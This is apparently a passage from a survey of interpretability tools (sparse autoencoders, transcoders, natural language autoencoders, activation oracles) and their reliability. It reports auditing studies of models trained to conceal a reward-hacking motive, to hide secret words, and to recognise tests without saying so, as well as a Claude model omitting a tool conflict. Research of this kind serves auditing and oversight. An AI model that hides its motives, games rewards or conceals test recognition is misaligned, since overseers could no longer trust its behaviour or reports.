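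Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data generated from known features. Three of the designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. In real models, autoencoders with partly random features scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Low reconstruction error and readable labels are therefore weak evidence that the model uses a feature.

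Transcoders have a similar problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 public transcoders and found that many features were near-copies of single neurons. These near-copies made up roughly half of all active features in late layers. The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting points. In a pair with a million features each, only about 22,000 features in one transcoder had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were near-copies of neurons.

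The neuron copies also accounted for most of the transcoder's agreement with the original layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how small changes in the input affected the output of the MLP and of the transcoder. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3 in one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The neuron copies alone also scored about 0.3, while the remaining features scored about 0.05.

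These findings weaken the case against neurons. Neurons respond to unrelated things across their full range of activations, but their strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons were clearly worse for building a replacement model. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. But when they kept only the most active neurons and trained a simple linear correction, the replacement model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders.

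Transcoders still reproduced the MLP's output more accurately and found more specific concepts. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, while almost no neurons did. The study mainly covers single-layer transcoders, so it provides less evidence about the cross-layer kind in Anthropic's graphs. Preliminary results for two cross-layer transcoders suggest that their connections across layers may not match the original model's computation.

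Lindsey and colleagues had already offered a partial answer to the poor results against simple baselines. Logistic regression needs labelled examples of a concept, so someone has to know what to look for. They expect that finding the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, and a graph can help people find one. This is a good reason to use graphs for exploration, but it doesn't address unstable features, because features from another training run might lead people to a different hypothesis.

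Intervention tests provide some protection. The answer "Sacramento" came from Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, so it remains evidence about that model even if a second transcoder would divide "Texas" into different features. The test shows that the chosen features can change the answer as predicted, but not that the model's computation naturally divides into those features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related objection that similar outputs can't distinguish between mechanisms that behave alike.

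An independent replication by the company Goodfire supports a similarly limited conclusion. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports that cross-layer transcoders found interesting structure in a language model, but it also reports signs that they may break a mechanism into parts differently from the model itself.

Researchers are also trying to train more faithful transcoders. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one proposal, Jacobian matching, which penalises a transcoder when its output responds to small input changes differently from the original layer's. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead started each feature from the direction that one neuron responds to. After training, 92% of the features still read from a direction similar to some neuron's, compared with 11% after a random start. The transcoder also reached the same training loss faster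 than from a random start. They caution that it is unclear whether the resulting features faithfully describe the layer's computation.

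## Describing internal states in words

Researchers still have to label learned features themselves. Some newer methods skip this step by training a language model to describe a hidden state in words. Like a backwards query, these methods turn a network's internal numbers into something people can read, but they output a statement about the hidden state rather than an input that might have produced it.

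### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method developed at Anthropic. An NLA resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that its middle step is a passage of English. One language model, the verbaliser, turns a hidden state into text, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the state from the text alone.

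The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt in which the hidden state replaces one token's embedding. At first it writes nonsense, because it has never received a state from a later layer in that position. Training therefore begins with a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably be representing at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these lists from the matching hidden states, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

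The main training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the original model on ordinary text and record hidden states h from one layer, often about two thirds of the way through.
2. Have the verbaliser write several explanations of each state.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each explanation into an estimate ĥ, and calculate the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce this distance, and adjust the verbaliser to make the explanations with the smallest distances more likely.

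The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through the choice of words. A penalty helps keep its text readable.

The reconstruction score is 1 minus the ratio of the NLA's average squared error to the error from always guessing the average state. If that guess has an error of 10 and the NLA has an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Using an NLA also takes a lot of computation, since it writes about 500 tokens for every state it describes.

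### What the explanations revealed about Claude

The explanations have helped researchers find the causes of strange behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the eventual language appeared in the explanations long before the model used it, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

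They also ran a controlled test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent then had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviour.

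According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented study, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. The choice of layer mattered, because NLAs trained on a later layer named individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

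Another use is to check whether a model recognises a safety test without mentioning it. The researchers read the explanations for 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any of them referred to a test. They flagged responses to 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. More realistic versions of the test prompts produced the same number of flags or fewer.

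These results suggest that the measure tracks something real, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading 26% as the model's own estimate or as the true share of tests it recognised. In a test about blackmail, the explanations flagged fewer responses than the model's written reasoning did, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

### False statements in the explanations

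NLAs often invent details. For a prompt about a man grabbing a carrot, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, another named a source that the text didn't mention. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Anthropic's results show that most claims in the explanations are implausible.

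The explanations were more reliable about the general theme than about names and quotations, and claims that recurred across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes and check anything important by other means. They could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, because nobody has correct answers against which to check claims about the model's reasoning.

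More training didn't solve the problem. In Anthropic's tests, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as reconstruction improved. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models and found that standard training made the explanations more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details.

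### Why a good reconstruction doesn't make every sentence true

Suppose a verbaliser always writes "dog" for states about cats and "cat" for states about dogs, and the reconstructor has learned to swap them back. The reconstructions are as good as before, but the text names the wrong animal. Denamganaï (2026) proved in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can detect such a consistent relabelling. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* draws the same distinction in philosophical terms, noting that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a state while wrongly describing what the state does.

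A false sentence can also remain in an explanation because the reconstructor ignores it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this on a public NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B by replacing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false ones. The reconstructor recovered the states well from the explanations, scoring 0.84 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Paraphrasing the explanations lowered the score only a little, but hiding their content words ruined it, so the reconstructor was relying on the general topic.

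The 2% is a lower bound, because the test missed most of the information in a control where the answer was known. The figure may also be low partly because the states hold little specific detail. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on hidden states, recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general topic. The verbaliser was therefore often filling in details that the state barely contained, if at all.

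Dingeto also found real cases of the cat-and-dog problem, using small models and artificial texts whose content was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the two halves of the NLA developed private codes: false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A separately trained reconstructor mostly did not use this wording, but it still responded to true claims.

There is less evidence of such codes in large NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the scores fell only slightly. Denamganaï found signs of private conventions in an NLA for Gemma-3-12B but none in one for Qwen2.5-7B. The warm start probably helps, since in early experiments without it, some of Anthropic's NLAs produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores went up.

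To measure how much a reader learns from the explanations, Denamganaï wrote a true description of each of about 95 conversations per model, along with false versions that changed one or two details. A language model then tried to pick the true description from the explanation. On a scale where 0% is no better than reading an unrelated explanation and 100% is perfect, it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When it read the conversation itself, it scored at least 92%. The explanations were much better for working out which conversation a state came from, a task closer to what the training rewards.

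### Attempts to make the explanations more accurate

Lek and colleagues changed the reward to score explanations on the whole range of states they imply. They reasoned that an explanation usually fits many possible states, and that you can't tell much from a single reconstruction about how those states vary. Suppose a state is one number. One explanation might fit states of −1 and 1 equally often, while another fits 0 three quarters of the time and −2 or 2 otherwise. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so the usual reward can't distinguish the two explanations. The new reward kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

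In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) let the verbaliser use states from several layers and tokens. Together with other changes, this reduced false claims and improved results on audit tasks such as detecting that a hint had misled a model. They also found that all audit results improve early in training, but long training can make some worse.

Dingeto's solution is to train the model under study so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its hidden states. A linear probe can then check what the verbaliser writes. On a model with 160 million parameters, a probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. But this only works for facts the developers chose in advance, and an NLA is most useful when it reveals something nobody thought to look for.

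### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a specific question about a hidden state, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. They made each oracle by further training a copy of the model whose hidden states it reads.

The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each hidden state, followed by the question. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the state v to the oracle's own state r at the placeholder:

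r′ = r + ‖r‖ × v / ‖v‖.

If r is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 2), its direction is (0, 1), so the new state is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). Rescaling v gives the added part the same length as r, whichever layer v came from.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a conversation's hidden instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the text that had produced the states. For Qwen3-8B, training took only 10 hours on one H100 processor.

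The oracles did better than untrained models on seven classification datasets that were not in their training data, including one on identifying languages. In harder tests, the oracles had to uncover a model's secret. One test used 20 "Taboo" models based on Gemma-2-9B, each of which gives hints about a word but never writes it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method that examines a model's internals. For secret instructions in a prompt, the figures were 59% and 52%.

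Good results can be misleading if the oracle reconstructs the prompt from a hidden state and answers from that. Hidden states contain enough information to recover a prompt exactly, so the answer may only reflect what anyone could have read in the prompt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists this among the main problems of current oracles, along with false and vague answers.

Karvonen and colleagues addressed the problem by training models on facts about 100 invented people, then prompting them with only a person's name. The oracles for the open models named facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, up from about 5% before oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but the facts weren't in the prompt, so the oracles must have found some of them in the hidden states.

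NLAs have also revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's hidden states from those of each Taboo model and had an NLA describe the difference.

### Blind spots after fine-tuning

Karvonen's oracles were trained on the original models and then used on altered versions. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles did worse when they were trained on the altered model itself. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), and then trained an oracle on each version.

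For models that gave helpful hints and had been trained only on the Taboo task, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret word did so only 35% of the time. This weakness was specific to the word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" tended to miss "leaf" but still found "moon", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

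A linear probe could still detect the word inside the oracle, and undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 made the word more likely to appear in its answer. A plausible explanation is that the word left a trace in every training example but was almost never the right answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

With models that refused to give hints, all the oracles did worse and the gap was smaller. The study covers one base model and five words, so the effect may not generalize. It still shows that an auditor can't treat an oracle's failure to mention a concept as evidence that the concept is absent.

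### Confidence and generic answers

Oracles produce an answer whether or not they have much information to base it on. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether any measure of confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones. It used four oracles and 20 secret words, with 6,000 questions per oracle for each method.

The simplest way to measure the oracle's confidence was to ask it for a number from 0 to 100. This was useless, and the oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time. A better method was to ask the same question 20 times and use the share of answers that matched the most common one as the confidence score. If the auditor had a list of possible words, the best method was forced choice, which meant calculating the probability the oracle assigned to each word.

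The table shows how often the oracles were right and how well each confidence measure worked. The second figure is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, forced choice | Stated confidence | Agreement over 20 answers | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
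| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Most wrong answers were generic. The oracle wrote something like "secret" or "password" instead of one of the 20 words, often copying a word from the question. In a third to a half of these cases, forced choice still found the right word, so the oracle had more information than its answer showed. Torrielli and colleagues also cite Jakkli and colleagues, who found that about half of an oracle's free answers on safety tasks were too vague to check.

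Forced choice works only if the list of options includes the right answer. An auditor looking for an unknown motive has no such list and must use repeated questions instead. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. They also found false answers from oracles harder to spot than those from NLAs, because an oracle can build a plausible story around the question.

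### A model with a known hidden property

Whether a model recognises a test depends on the prompt, unlike a secret word, which stays the same in every conversation. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, but to leave any mention of tests out of its written reasoning. The sign serves as an answer key, showing for each prompt whether the model recognised a test. When the instructions stated that the conversation was not a test, the sign appeared in less than 1% of answers on every dataset they tried.

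The researchers then tried to predict the sign from hidden states just before the model began to reason. They asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in "evaluation" or "deployment", and compared its predictions with those from linear probes and the Jacobian Lens. The Jacobian Lens translates a hidden state into likely words using an average linear approximation of the later layers. None of these tools had learned what § meant. The table gives results for the best version of each method on the same scale as before, where 0.5 is chance.

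| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

No method worked reliably on all four sets. The BBH figures are also less impressive than they look, because the BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with a score of 0.97. The best version reached a median of 0.58 even without the oracle's special training, so the training added little.

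The sign is an imperfect ground truth because it matched the original model's remarks about exam-like questions but not its remarks about what a tester might be trying to find out. The study also covered only one model and did not include NLAs, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic's measurements of unspoken test recognition are accurate. It does show that a method can find a secret word and still be poor at detecting a belief that changes from prompt to prompt.

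### From a description to causes and effects

Even a true description of a state doesn't show which part of the input produced it or whether the model used it. In Nikolaou and colleagues' "lazy dog" experiment, for example, an accurate description of the final state could mention the Wikipedia passage, even though the passage made no difference to the answer.

A description can also omit a cause that left a trace in the state. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then removed the hint and ran them again to see whether it had determined the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the hidden state, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. Answers from activation oracles revealed little about it either.

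To find causes, researchers have to change something and run the model again. One of the prompts that Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian contained the word "vodka", which looked like an obvious trigger. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced it with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. This result was consistent with the explanations, which had already mentioned Russian before the word "vodka".

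An NLA also offers a new way to change a hidden state, because the reconstructor can turn an edited explanation into numbers. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to rhyme with "grab it", the explanation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted related words. They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, then added the scaled difference between the results to the model's hidden state.

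The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is evidence that the state affected the rhyme, but the edit worked only about half the time and sometimes produced strange text. In another test, the instructions rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd numbers more common than a random change did, although the model's original behaviour depended heavily on small details of the setup.

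Descriptions can also suggest where to use slower methods. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that both numbers contributed to the output but that the model's earlier answer had more influence.
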